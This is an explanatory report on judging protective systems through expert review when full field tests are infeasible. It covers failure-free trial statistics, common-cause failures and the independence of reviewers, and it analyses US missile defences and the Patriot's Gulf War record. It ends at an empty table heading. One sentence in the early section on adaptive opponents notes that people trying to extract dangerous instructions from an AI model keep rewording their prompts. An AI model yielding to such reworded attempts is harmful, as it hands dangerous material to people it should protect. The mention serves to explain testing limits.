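# Estimating the effectiveness of protective systems by expert review when field testing is infeasible

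## Why some protective systems cannot be tested, and what reviewers use instead

A protective system is equipment, software, rules or people meant to prevent or limit a harm. Some protective systems cannot be field tested, meaning tried as a whole under the conditions they are meant for, with a real or realistic threat. A shield against nuclear missiles is one example. Its builders can fire interceptors at their own target missiles, on a date and along a path they choose, but they cannot stage an attack in which an enemy launches real warheads without warning, along with whatever decoys it has kept secret. Governments must still decide whether to buy the shield and how far to trust it. They can turn to independent assessors, people or organisations that neither built the system nor answer to those who did. These assessors work from physics, partial tests, simulations, records and judgement,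 and anyone can compare their estimate with the developer's claim.

Field tests are infeasible for four main reasons. First, some tests would cause the harm the system is meant to prevent. To test a reactor's emergency cooling in full, engineers would have to break a main coolant pipe on a reactor at power. Second, some events are too rare. A dam built for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood will almost certainly not meet one during its acceptance trials. Third, opponents adapt. A missile force can add decoys after watching a test, and someone trying to extract dangerous instructions from an AI model can try a new wording every minute, so good results against last year's attacks may not carry over to this year's. Fourth, some systems do not exist yet. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, point out that engineers can properly measure reliability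 only once a system is in use, yet need forecasts of it while they are still designing. Those forecasts have to allow for decisions about manufacture, use and maintenance that nobody has made yet. A missile shield faces the first three problems, and any planned upgrade to it faces the fourth.

### How much a run of successes proves

For a system that stands idle until something goes wrong, engineers usually state reliability as a probability of failure on demand: the chance that the system fails on an occasion that calls for it. Call that chance p. If the trials do not influence one another, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad system is unlikely to produce a long unbroken run, so a long unbroken run is evidence that p is small. By convention analysts often ask for 95% confidence. They choose n large enough that a system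 with a failure probability of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. A target of 1 failure in 100 demands requires about 300 failure-free trials, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Conversely, twenty successes in twenty trials support only the claim that the failure probability is below roughly 1 in 7.

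This is the most favourable case. A single failure in the series raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. If engineers then repair the fault, the repair may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. The trials must also be representative, with the same mixture of easy and hard demands as real use. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" describes how likely a bad system would have been to fail the test, not the probability that this particular system is good.

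When failures are rare, the rule can require more testing than is practical, as it does for driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, however, and estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

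Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now driven nearly the smaller distance. In September 2026 it reported over 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence of a kind nobody had in 2016, but it is the company's own analysis, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not directly answer Kalra and Paddock's question. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. More importantly here, the evidence came from use, after the public had begun to ride in the cars. A taxi fleet can build up a record this way because it meets millions of ordinary demands and a single failure harms few people, whereas a missile shield may meet only one demand in its lifetime.

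### Where testing runs out altogether

Some targets are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. American civil aviation guidance calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider this excessive, because 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a target. They calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours without failure first, or about 114,000 years.

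Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers running ten copies at once would wait 114,000 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

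Fixing faults as they are found does not close the gap. In test data from a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving rare ones that each take a long time to find and improve reliability only slightly when removed.

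All of this assumes an observer with no prior knowledge, but real assessors have some. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the driverless-car mileage to take that knowledge into account. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. With only 10% confidence beforehand, the requirement rises to 476 million. The result therefore depends heavily on what the assessor could justifiably believe before the first trial, especially when the test is short. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected to readers who had interpreted their work as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software. They wrote that the limit varies with the system and with the evidence that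 people can collect about it.

### Four meanings of "it works"

Disputes about protective systems often arise because people use one word for different quantities. A hypothetical example is a storm-surge barrier whose gates must close when the sea rises.

| Kind of performance | Meaning | The barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | What the developer, owner or sponsor says the system will achieve | The gates will fail in at most 1 surge in 1,000 |
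| Demonstrated | What the system has achieved in tests, under the conditions of those tests | 40 closings out of 40, all in calm weather |
| Assessed | What an independent assessor concludes the system would achieve in real use | The gates will fail in about 1 surge in 50 |
| Realised | What the system achieved when people needed it | The gates closed in 5 surges out of 6 over 30 years |

Everyone here may be honest. The owner took the claim from design calculations. By the 3/p rule, the forty successful closings support only a failure probability below about 1 in 13, and only for calm weather. The assessor noticed that both backup generators stand in a basement that a large surge would flood. Six surges are too few to settle who was right, but they provide some evidence. The chance of at least one failure in six surges was 11% on the assessor's figure and 0.6% on the owner's.

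Bedford and colleagues roughly describe a system's reliability in use as its designed reliability, minus losses from faulty manufacture, misuse and poor maintenance, plus any gains from later modifications. A test by the developer's own staff on a new, carefully maintained unit leaves out most of these losses.

### What a reviewer works from

Reviewers can draw their firmest conclusions from physical limits, but nearly all of these conclusions are that a design cannot work. For example, if an interceptor's speed and the position of its radar leave too little time to reach a warhead, better software will not help. A design within every physical limit can still fail for many other reasons.

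Component tests are cheap enough to repeat, and engineers can calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. But the calculation needs a description of how the parts interact, which engineers often take from the design. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the calculation will then miss mistakes in the design, such as an omitted requirement. Strengthening one part of a structure also doesn't always make the whole safer, because it sometimes shifts the load to another part that cannot bear it.

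A simulation, a calculation that imitates the system and its threat, can cover far more cases than a test range. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report that Waymo had driven over 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020. They add that simulated results count only as far as the simulation can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011. Cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment works as intended and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

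In fault analysis, engineers work back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, or forward from each part's possible failures to their effects, and then assign probabilities. The resulting estimate omits any path to disaster that nobody thought of. Littlewood and Strigini complained that conventional hardware analyses left out design faults, although many accidents in complex systems seem to start with them. Mathematical proofs about software are limited in a similar way, because they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

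Records of comparable systems provide evidence from actual use, but they can mislead an assessor if the sample is small or the new system is too different from the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software. They asked whether, and how closely, an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

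The quality of the development process is a popular substitute for all of these. Suppose a method of building software has met its reliability target in all n of its projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it. The probability that the next project succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short, which is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Aviation nonetheless relies on process. The committee behind its software guidelines concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and set out good practice instead. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on flight-critical computers, although *Design for Validation* records that the authority's head of avionics conceded he could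 not fully verify the software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the resulting software.

Every assessment relies on expert judgement, because somebody has to decide how much each piece of evidence should count. For an unbuilt system, there may be little else to rely on. Simply asking a specialist for a number works badly. Bedford and colleagues list four standard biases: experts may have an interest in a particular answer, combine their own figures incoherently, adjust too little from an earlier estimate, or overrate events that are easy to remember. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining numerical estimates with their uncertainty. It is meant to limit such errors, partly by separating the person who decides, the experts who estimate, and the analyst who selects the experts and combines their answers.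 Reviewers can check the accuracy of the estimates only by comparing them with outcomes.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat. For a product with both a good process behind it and a long test without failures, Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They also defend asking for probabilities for design faults, a practice that some engineers want to end because they think it tempts people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini seem to be right, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and a calculation that ends in low confidence is still useful to whoever has to decide.

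### When defences fail together, and reviewers too

Designers often try to reach a demanding target by combining several defences. Suppose each of the storm barrier's two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one surge in 50 floods the basement and disables both, the second generator adds very little. This is called a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several supposedly separate defences.

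The calculated failure probability of a system with redundant programs depends heavily on whether the programs are assumed to fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which three programs, written by separate teams, vote on every answer once a second. Each program errs once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the system's probability of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing is a poor check on the assumption. In another of the paper's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who inferred independence from that result would overestimate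 the system's reliability several hundredfold.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody, so teams that never meet still make mistakes on the same inputs.

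Reviewers can all make the same mistake. If five assessors rely on the developer's simulation and it is wrong, all five will be wrong, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the simulation itself. In practice, an assessor's independence depends on funding, access and freedom to publish.

An assessor who hopes for the next contract has an interest in the answer, which Bedford and colleagues put first among the biases they list. A developer can pay for a review without biasing it, but someone else should choose the assessor, and neither the fee nor future work should depend on the finding. The assessor needs access to the raw results, including failed tests, and ideally the chance to run tests that the developer did not think of. Otherwise the assessor can only check whether the developer's reasoning follows from the facts the developer chose to share. Freedom to publish is often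 the hardest condition to secure, because developers tend to grant access in exchange for confidentiality. Littlewood and Strigini name market-driven secrecy as one of the obstacles to learning which methods work. If the developer decides which reviews appear, the public will see mostly favourable ones and will not know how many others there were.

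## United States defences against intercontinental missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase). On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the midcourse phase) and falls back through the atmosphere in the last minute. The United States has one system that protects its mainland from such warheads, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which has interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome. Its most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which would ram missiles during the boost phase.

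Nobody can test orbiting interceptors or the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system under the conditions of a real attack. The orbiting interceptors do not exist yet, so an assessor has to start with physics calculations. GMD has a record of 20 intercept tests, and the assessor has to judge how far those results apply to a real attack.

The fullest public assessment of both is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025). The society, the leading American organisation of physicists, recruited a ten-member panel, mostly from universities and national laboratories. One member, Philip Coyle, had run the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The panel worked from public information and chose a fairly easy case for the defence: a single North Korean ICBM, or ten launched in quick succession, each with one warhead that does not manoeuvre.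 It did not consider attacks by Russia or China. A defence that fails in the North Korean case would almost certainly fail against those countries too, but success would be little evidence that it could stop their missiles.

### From burn time to the number of satellites

An interceptor in low orbit passes over North Korea only briefly, so the defender needs enough interceptors to keep at least one nearby at all times. The number depends on how far each can fly before the missile has accelerated its warhead to the speed it needs.

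The time available to intercept a missile depends on how long it burns. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds and its solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for only about 170. The panel calculated that the interceptor must hit the Hwasong-15 within 285 seconds of launch and the Hwasong-18 within 165.

The defender also loses time at the start. Cloud can hide a missile from satellites until it has climbed about 7 km, which takes roughly 45 seconds for a liquid-fuel missile and 30 for a solid-fuel one. Computers then need another 20 and 15 seconds, respectively, to work out its direction, so the earliest firing times are 65 and 45 seconds after launch. The panel took these times from simulations in a 2003 American Physical Society study, as it explained in the society's supplement *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025). The times don't include any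 allowance for deciding whether to fire, but the panel also ran its figures with 30 seconds for a decision.

The interceptor's speed determines how much ground it can cover in the time left. The panel assumed an average acceleration a of 10 g up to a speed v of 4 km per second. If T is the flight time, a simple estimate of the reach r is

r = vT − v²/(2a).

The last term, about 82 km here, is the distance lost while the interceptor accelerates. Against a Hwasong-15 with no decision time, T is 285 − 65 = 220 seconds and the reach is about 800 km.

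A rough count of satellites follows from this. The panel placed the interceptors in orbits that keep them between 45° north and 45° south, a band with an area A of about 361 million square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 800 km covers 2 million. It therefore takes about 180 interceptors to have one within reach of the launch site on average. If k missiles rise together from neighbouring sites, k interceptors must be within reach at once, so the number needed is roughly

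N = kA/(πr²).

The table compares this estimate with the panel's figures for ten missiles.

| Missile and decision time | Flight time | Reach | Rough estimate | Panel's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, none | 220 s | 800 km | 1,800 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15, 30 s | 190 s | 680 km | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18, none | 120 s | 400 km | 7,200 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18, 30 s | 90 s | 280 km | 14,800 | 36,000 |

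The panel's figures are 2.2 to 2.4 times higher throughout, probably mainly because the rough estimate provides one interceptor per missile only on average, so there would sometimes be none. The panel required at least one per missile at every moment, so there would often be more than one. It also put the reach in the first row at about 1,000 km, so meeting its requirement may take more satellites than the table suggests.

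The differences between rows are closely similar under the two methods. Replacing liquid-fuel missiles with solid-fuel ones halves an interceptor's reach and so quarters the area it covers, which quadruples the number of satellites needed. The panel's minimum is 400 satellites against a single Hwasong-15 and 1,600 against a single Hwasong-18. Defending against four Hwasong-15s launched together also takes about 1,600, or 2,200 with time for a decision. An attacker gains most by firing all its missiles at once, because fresh interceptors drift into place within about 200 seconds.

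The panel assumed, in the defender's favour, that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or the northern edge of the other states. Protecting Alaska would require hitting the missile 20 to 25 seconds earlier. By the rough formula, that would increase the number of satellites by about 30% for the Hwasong-15 and nearly 60% for the Hwasong-18. However, the panel noted that orbits chosen to keep satellites longer near the right latitude might cut the total by up to half, although the spread of possible flight paths would limit the reduction.

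### Where the estimates disagree

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a second group (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) later did a similar calculation for Golden Dome. Their estimates range from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the missile and the interceptor's characteristics. This agreement adds only a little confidence, because both groups rely on much the same geometry and partly on the same 2003 detection times. The main disputes are over the inputs to the calculation.

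Lair and colleagues borrowed their method from a 1990 paper in which Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that orbiting interceptors would be cost-effective against the Soviet SS-18. Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds from launch until the missile had released its last warhead. Using data from a Russian space rocket built from the same two stages, Lair and colleagues worked out that the engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. An interceptor that arrived at 595 seconds would be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads. If the defender fires 45 seconds after launch, moving the deadline for interception from 600 to 264 seconds shrinks the area each interceptor covers more than sixfold, or threefold if 100 seconds are added for the release of warheads. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticised the 1990 paper at the time, estimated that a newer Soviet missile burned for 180 seconds,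 and Russian data later gave a figure of 186 seconds.

Better technology could change the other inputs. Lair and colleagues considered firing as early as 15 seconds after launch, which would require a breakthrough in sensors and an almost fully automatic system. They warned that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch. By the rough formula, firing at 15 seconds instead of 45 would cut the number of interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-18s from 16,000 to about 9,500. Raising the interceptor's speed to 6 km per second as well would cut it to about 5,000. However, the faster interceptor would be heavier, and the 2003 study found that 4 km per second gave the lightest constellation overall. Supporters are therefore right that progress matters a great deal, but these improvements would still leave the number in the thousands.

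Launch prices have fallen sharply. Using 2012 prices for hardware and launch, the American Physical Society panel estimated an initial cost of $8 billion to $13 billion for 400 interceptors, and $100 billion to $180 billion for the 5,500 needed to defend against ten Hwasong-15s while allowing time for a decision. It noted that SpaceX expected to build and launch its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million per tonne, less than a tenth of the 2012 figure. At that price, the 5,500 interceptors, which weigh 0.6 tonnes each with their housings, would cost about $10 billion.

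An attacker can raise this apparently affordable cost by adding missiles. Each missile that North Korea adds to the salvo requires another 550 interceptors, which would cost about $1 billion even at Starlink prices. The panel estimated that a missile costs $20 million. The United States might accept spending 50 times as much as North Korea, but it could hardly do so against China. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing. The panel doubted that a weapon that must work the first time could be built as cheaply as a communications satellite, which can fail without much harm.

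### The panel's own error

The American Physical Society (2022) announced in September that the 2022 edition of the report contained technical errors in its section on boost-phase defence, although nine outside experts had reviewed the report and the society's council had approved it. According to The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022), the errors made a new plan for shooting down missiles look less effective than it was.

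Neither the revised report nor its supplement lists the figures the panel corrected, but some of the new material is easy to identify. North Korea first flew the Hwasong-18 in April 2023, so the calculations for that missile cannot have appeared in the first edition. The analysis of interceptors fired from drones or ships near North Korea is now based on a 2024 paper by four members of the panel. They found that drones over the Sea of Japan carrying 5 km/s interceptors could protect the whole continental United States from a Hwasong-15, but only if North Korean air defences reach no more than 100 km offshore and the drones fire as soon as a firing solution exists. If the air defences reach 200 km, the safe area almost disappears. The drones could do little or nothing against the Hwasong-18.

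The panel's overall conclusion hardly changed. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (February 2022) quoted its finding that few of the main challenges had been solved and that many would probably remain for 15 years or more. The 2025 edition ends in nearly the same words. The society's 2003 study had been just as negative. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), it judged none of the boost-phase concepts it examined viable for the foreseeable future. Still, the episode is a warning about expert review, because the nine reviewers did not prevent a significant error that happened to favour the conclusion the society had already reached in 2003.

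### What twenty tests show

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system already exists, so its assessors have more information than they would for a proposed system. In an attack, radars near North Korea and satellites would detect the launch within about a minute. Larger radars would then track the warhead and the objects travelling with it. Operators would launch interceptors from Alaska or California, each carrying a kill vehicle, a 1.4-metre device that steers into its target and destroys it by impact. The kill vehicle has an infrared sensor and a stored description of a warhead's expected appearance. It first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds.

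To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Pentagon exempted the system from the usual rule that a weapon must pass its tests before the military buys it. The Pentagon installed most of the interceptors in their silos before their design had succeeded in an intercept test.

Between 1999 and 2024 the interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. The American Physical Society panel described the tests as scripted and designed for success. The crews knew when the target would fly. In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several missiles at once. As of 2021 no flight test had included complex countermeasures, which the Pentagon defines as penetration aids together with movements of the target that make it harder to recognise.

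Later tests have not filled this gap. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report covering fiscal 2025 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), records no GMD interceptor launch that year. DOT&E monitors weapons tests separately from the agencies that develop the weapons. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an ICBM, and GMD used the data to simulate an intercept. DOT&E repeated a complaint it has made since fiscal 2022 that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to imitate combat.

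The sample is also small. If all 20 tests had been identical trials of one design, 11 hits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77% for the true success rate. But the interceptors have carried three types of kill vehicle with different success rates, so the overall rate of 55% does not describe any one of them.

The simulations that might compensate for the lack of flight tests are themselves poorly validated. The American Physical Society panel reported that the Missile Defense Agency routinely used optimistic simulations of the system's performance, and that neither the Pentagon's intelligence service nor its testing office had validated the simulated threats. DOT&E has since reported faster progress on independent checks, but large gaps remain. The Missile Defense Agency had been developing a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system, but withdrew the funding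 in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E concluded that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

### Why decoys matter so much

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon released beside a warhead follows the same path. The attacker can shape and warm balloons to resemble the warhead on radar and in infrared. It can also hide the warhead inside a balloon, so the defence has no bare warhead to look for. In GMD's tests, by contrast, engineers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference.

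If the defence cannot distinguish warheads from decoys, it has to shoot at every object that might be a warhead. GMD has 44 interceptors, and its operators plan to fire four or five at each such object. At four per object, a missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44.

It is less certain whether North Korea has such decoys. In 1999 American intelligence agencies predicted that countries like it would have countermeasures by the time they flew long-range missiles. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed. The American Physical Society panel conceded that an attacker might need flight tests to be sure that lookalike decoys work. Balloons that enclose the warhead are a bigger worry, because engineers may be able to test them adequately on the ground, where nobody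 can watch. Many devices that are simple in principle fail on their first flight, as North Korean missiles have, so the decoys might fail too. That possibility is not evidence that GMD can distinguish working decoys from warheads.

The Pentagon's planned improvements include the Next Generation Interceptor, due around 2028. It will carry several kill vehicles, so each launch can deal with several objects. This helps against a few decoys but much less against dozens.

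### Four shots at one warhead

In October 2017 Trump said in a television interview that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97% of the time. No test record supports that figure for a single interceptor. It most likely comes from a calculation for several. If each shot succeeds with probability 0.55 and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

1 − 0.45⁴ = 0.96.

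If each shot has a 58% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 97%. This calculation uses a success rate from scripted tests and assumes that the shots are independent. As with the storm barrier's two generators, a common-cause failure would defeat all four shots together. The American Physical Society panel cites as examples a design flaw shared by all the interceptors and an inability to pick out the warhead. A nuclear explosion in space could also cause such a failure. The panel calculated that one megaton detonated at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, through which the tracking radars could not follow a target.

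If there is a 30% chance that a shared fault defeats all four interceptors, and each shot otherwise succeeds 55% of the time, the chance of stopping the warhead falls to 0.7 × 0.96, or 67%. Adding interceptors barely helps, because the chance can't rise above 70%. The 30% is only an illustration. Nobody outside the programme knows the true figure, and the tests can't reveal it because they have not included the conditions most likely to cause a shared fault. GMD has fired more than one interceptor at the same target only once.

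With ten missiles the assumptions matter more. Four shots at each of ten warheads would take 40 of the 44 interceptors.

| Assumption | One warhead stopped | All ten stopped | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 96% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 30% chance of a fault affecting the whole defence | 67% | 46% | 3.3 |
| 30% chance of a shared fault for each warhead separately | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |

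Even on the most generous assumption, at least one warhead gets through in a third of such attacks. The second and third rows have the same average but very different risks. A flaw shared by every interceptor either has no effect or lets all ten warheads through. If the uncertainty is instead about whether each warhead is well hidden, the defence will nearly always stop some and miss others.

The table assumes that no decoys draw fire. If each missile carries one convincing decoy, there are 20 objects and about two interceptors for each. The chance of stopping all ten warheads is about 10% if interceptor failures are independent. With three decoys per missile, there is roughly one interceptor per object, and the chance falls to about 1 in 400.

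The defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. This tactic has never been tested with GMD, and it would require a sensor that can confirm that the interceptor destroyed a warhead rather than a balloon or a piece of rocket.

### Three decades of reviews

Reviewers have pointed out these weaknesses since before the system existed. The Pentagon's own missile defence organisation commissioned a panel under General Larry Welch, which in 1998 called the programme a "rush to failure" because it lacked a realistic plan, and recommended restructuring it completely.

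JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, studied the decoy problem at the request of Congress in 2010. They proposed that government and university laboratories test alternative designs in simulation and play the enemy, with the full inside knowledge of the programme that outsiders normally lack. The Missile Defense Agency released an unclassified summary seven years after the request.

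In 2012 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that no practical missile defence can avoid the problem of telling warheads from other objects, and that GMD lacked features long known to make such a defence effective, even against limited threats. It recommended new interceptors and a chain of shorter-wavelength radars, which show finer detail. The radars would track the objects for longer and send the data to the kill vehicle in flight. The committee also advised the Pentagon to stop spending money on boost-phase defence, which it judged neither practical nor cost-effective for the foreseeable future.

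The Pentagon apparently judged it infeasible to start GMD over. It refurbished interceptors and built a new radar in Alaska, though with a longer wavelength than the committee wanted. The American Physical Society panel thought the programme had addressed some of the problems these reviews identified but had not solved them, and it blamed much of this on political pressure and deadlines. That seems fair for the 2004 deployment, but the decoy problem would probably have remained difficult on any schedule.

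### The claims beside the assessments

When Trump announced his chosen design for Golden Dome in 2025, he put its success rate at nearly 100%. No design was detailed enough for anyone to check that figure, and according to Lair and colleagues, the general in charge of the programme has resisted giving details of its parts. Official and independent judgements appear to differ considerably.

| Source | System | Judgement |
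|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2017 | GMD | Succeeds 97% of the time |
| Trump, 2025 | Golden Dome | Success rate of nearly 100% |
| DOT&E, fiscal 2025 | GMD | Has shown it can defend against a few missiles with simple countermeasures, if all its sensors are available |
| National Academies, 2012 | GMD | Shortcomings limit it even against modestly improved threats |
| National Academies, 2012 | Boost-phase defences | Not practical or cost-effective under real-world conditions |
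| American Physical Society, 2025 | GMD | Effectiveness in battle is likely to be low |

DOT&E gives no percentage. It describes demonstrated performance and limits its assessment to the conditions of the tests, which involved few missiles, simple countermeasures and every radar in place. DOT&E has access to classified data and puts its fuller findings in a classified report. The American Physical Society panel was more independent of the Pentagon but had only public information. DOT&E and the panel disagree less than the table suggests, and both differ much more from the president than from each other. The panel quoted almost the same sentence from DOT&E's previous report, and accepted that GMD may offer some protection against one or a few missiles of the simplest kind.

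### The case for building them anyway

The Missile Defense Agency has given practical reasons for testing so rarely. The American Physical Society panel put the cost of a GMD flight test at $200 million to $300 million, and both the agency and the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) have said that more tests would require more trained staff and better ranges. The agency also regards a successful test as a message to adversaries that their missiles may be useless. This aim is legitimate, but it weakens the tests as evidence because it gives the agency good reason to avoid hard ones. DOT&E rejected the agency's master test plan in December 2024 for lack of resources, and the agency has since begun to plan more frequent tests. The agency's director told a Senate subcommittee that it was moving fast to provide effective defences and was adopting modern digital simulations and tools (Collins, 2025).

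Supporters also argue that the technology has advanced since most of the reviews. In November 2020 a Navy ship destroyed a target with the range of an ICBM, using an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles. The conditions were highly favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position, but few people had expected this use when the Navy began developing the interceptor. Some supporters also point to the shorter-range defences that have intercepted missiles in recent wars, but those systems face slower missiles, and many work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys.

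The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents Golden Dome as a way to protect Americans from missile attack and recalls Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield with several layers, each with its own opportunity to shoot. Layers are a better argument for effectiveness than the four-shot calculation because they need not all fail for the same reason. A balloon that fools GMD is useless against an interceptor that hits the rocket before the balloon is released. If the first layer stopped half the missiles and the second stopped 67% of the rest, together they would stop about 84%. But the layers are not fully independent. The American Physical Society panel pointed out that a boost-phase hit may destroy the rocket but leave the warhead intact, tumbling among debris that makes it harder for the next layer to recognise.

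The Pentagon's 2022 policy review set three modest aims for GMD: to prevent small-scale nuclear blackmail, make an attacker unsure of success, and limit the damage if deterrence fails. A system with a 67% chance of stopping one crude missile would go some way towards all three. The Atlantic Council has published an argument that this limited approach will no longer suffice, partly because North Korea is building more missiles. The panel wrote that defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, since a single warhead could kill a million people. But by the same reasoning, a partial defence that stopped half of ten warheads could save millions.

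Partial defence is useful against a weak opponent that cannot respond, but Russia and China can. Russia has announced several new weapons designed to get past American defences, and China has been building hundreds of missile silos, possibly for the same reason. Lair and colleagues judged that both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures to interceptors in orbit. Overestimating the defence's effectiveness is also dangerous, because a president who believes it works 97% of the time may take risks in a crisis that he would avoid if he thought the figure was closer to 67%.

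## The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

Unlike the American defence against intercontinental missiles, the Patriot has faced real attacks. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 81 ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the Patriot had to deal with about 44 of them. No country had used a missile defence in combat before. The war did not settle how effective the Patriot was, even though combat should be the most realistic field test possible. The official success rate fell from nearly 100% to 59% by April 1992, and some outsiders put it close to zero. The estimates differed so widely because officials changed their definition of success and the equipment recorded very little of what happened.

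The American army designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept short-range missiles. When its interceptor gets close to the target, a radar fuse sets off an explosive charge that throws out about 900 metal pellets, which are likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres. Iraq's missile, the Al-Hussein, was a Soviet Scud with longer fuel tanks and a lighter warhead. It arrived at about 2 km per second, faster than the missiles the Patriot was built to stop, and it usually broke up on the way down, leaving a stream of debris behind the warhead.

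*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) is the fullest independent review of the dispute. It began as the work of an American Physical Society panel. According to the review, Patriot units normally ran without data recorders, apparently because the army feared that recorders might cause malfunctions. Crews could print out what the radar detected only by pressing a button during the attack, and they seldom did.

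### The official figures

| Date | Official success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
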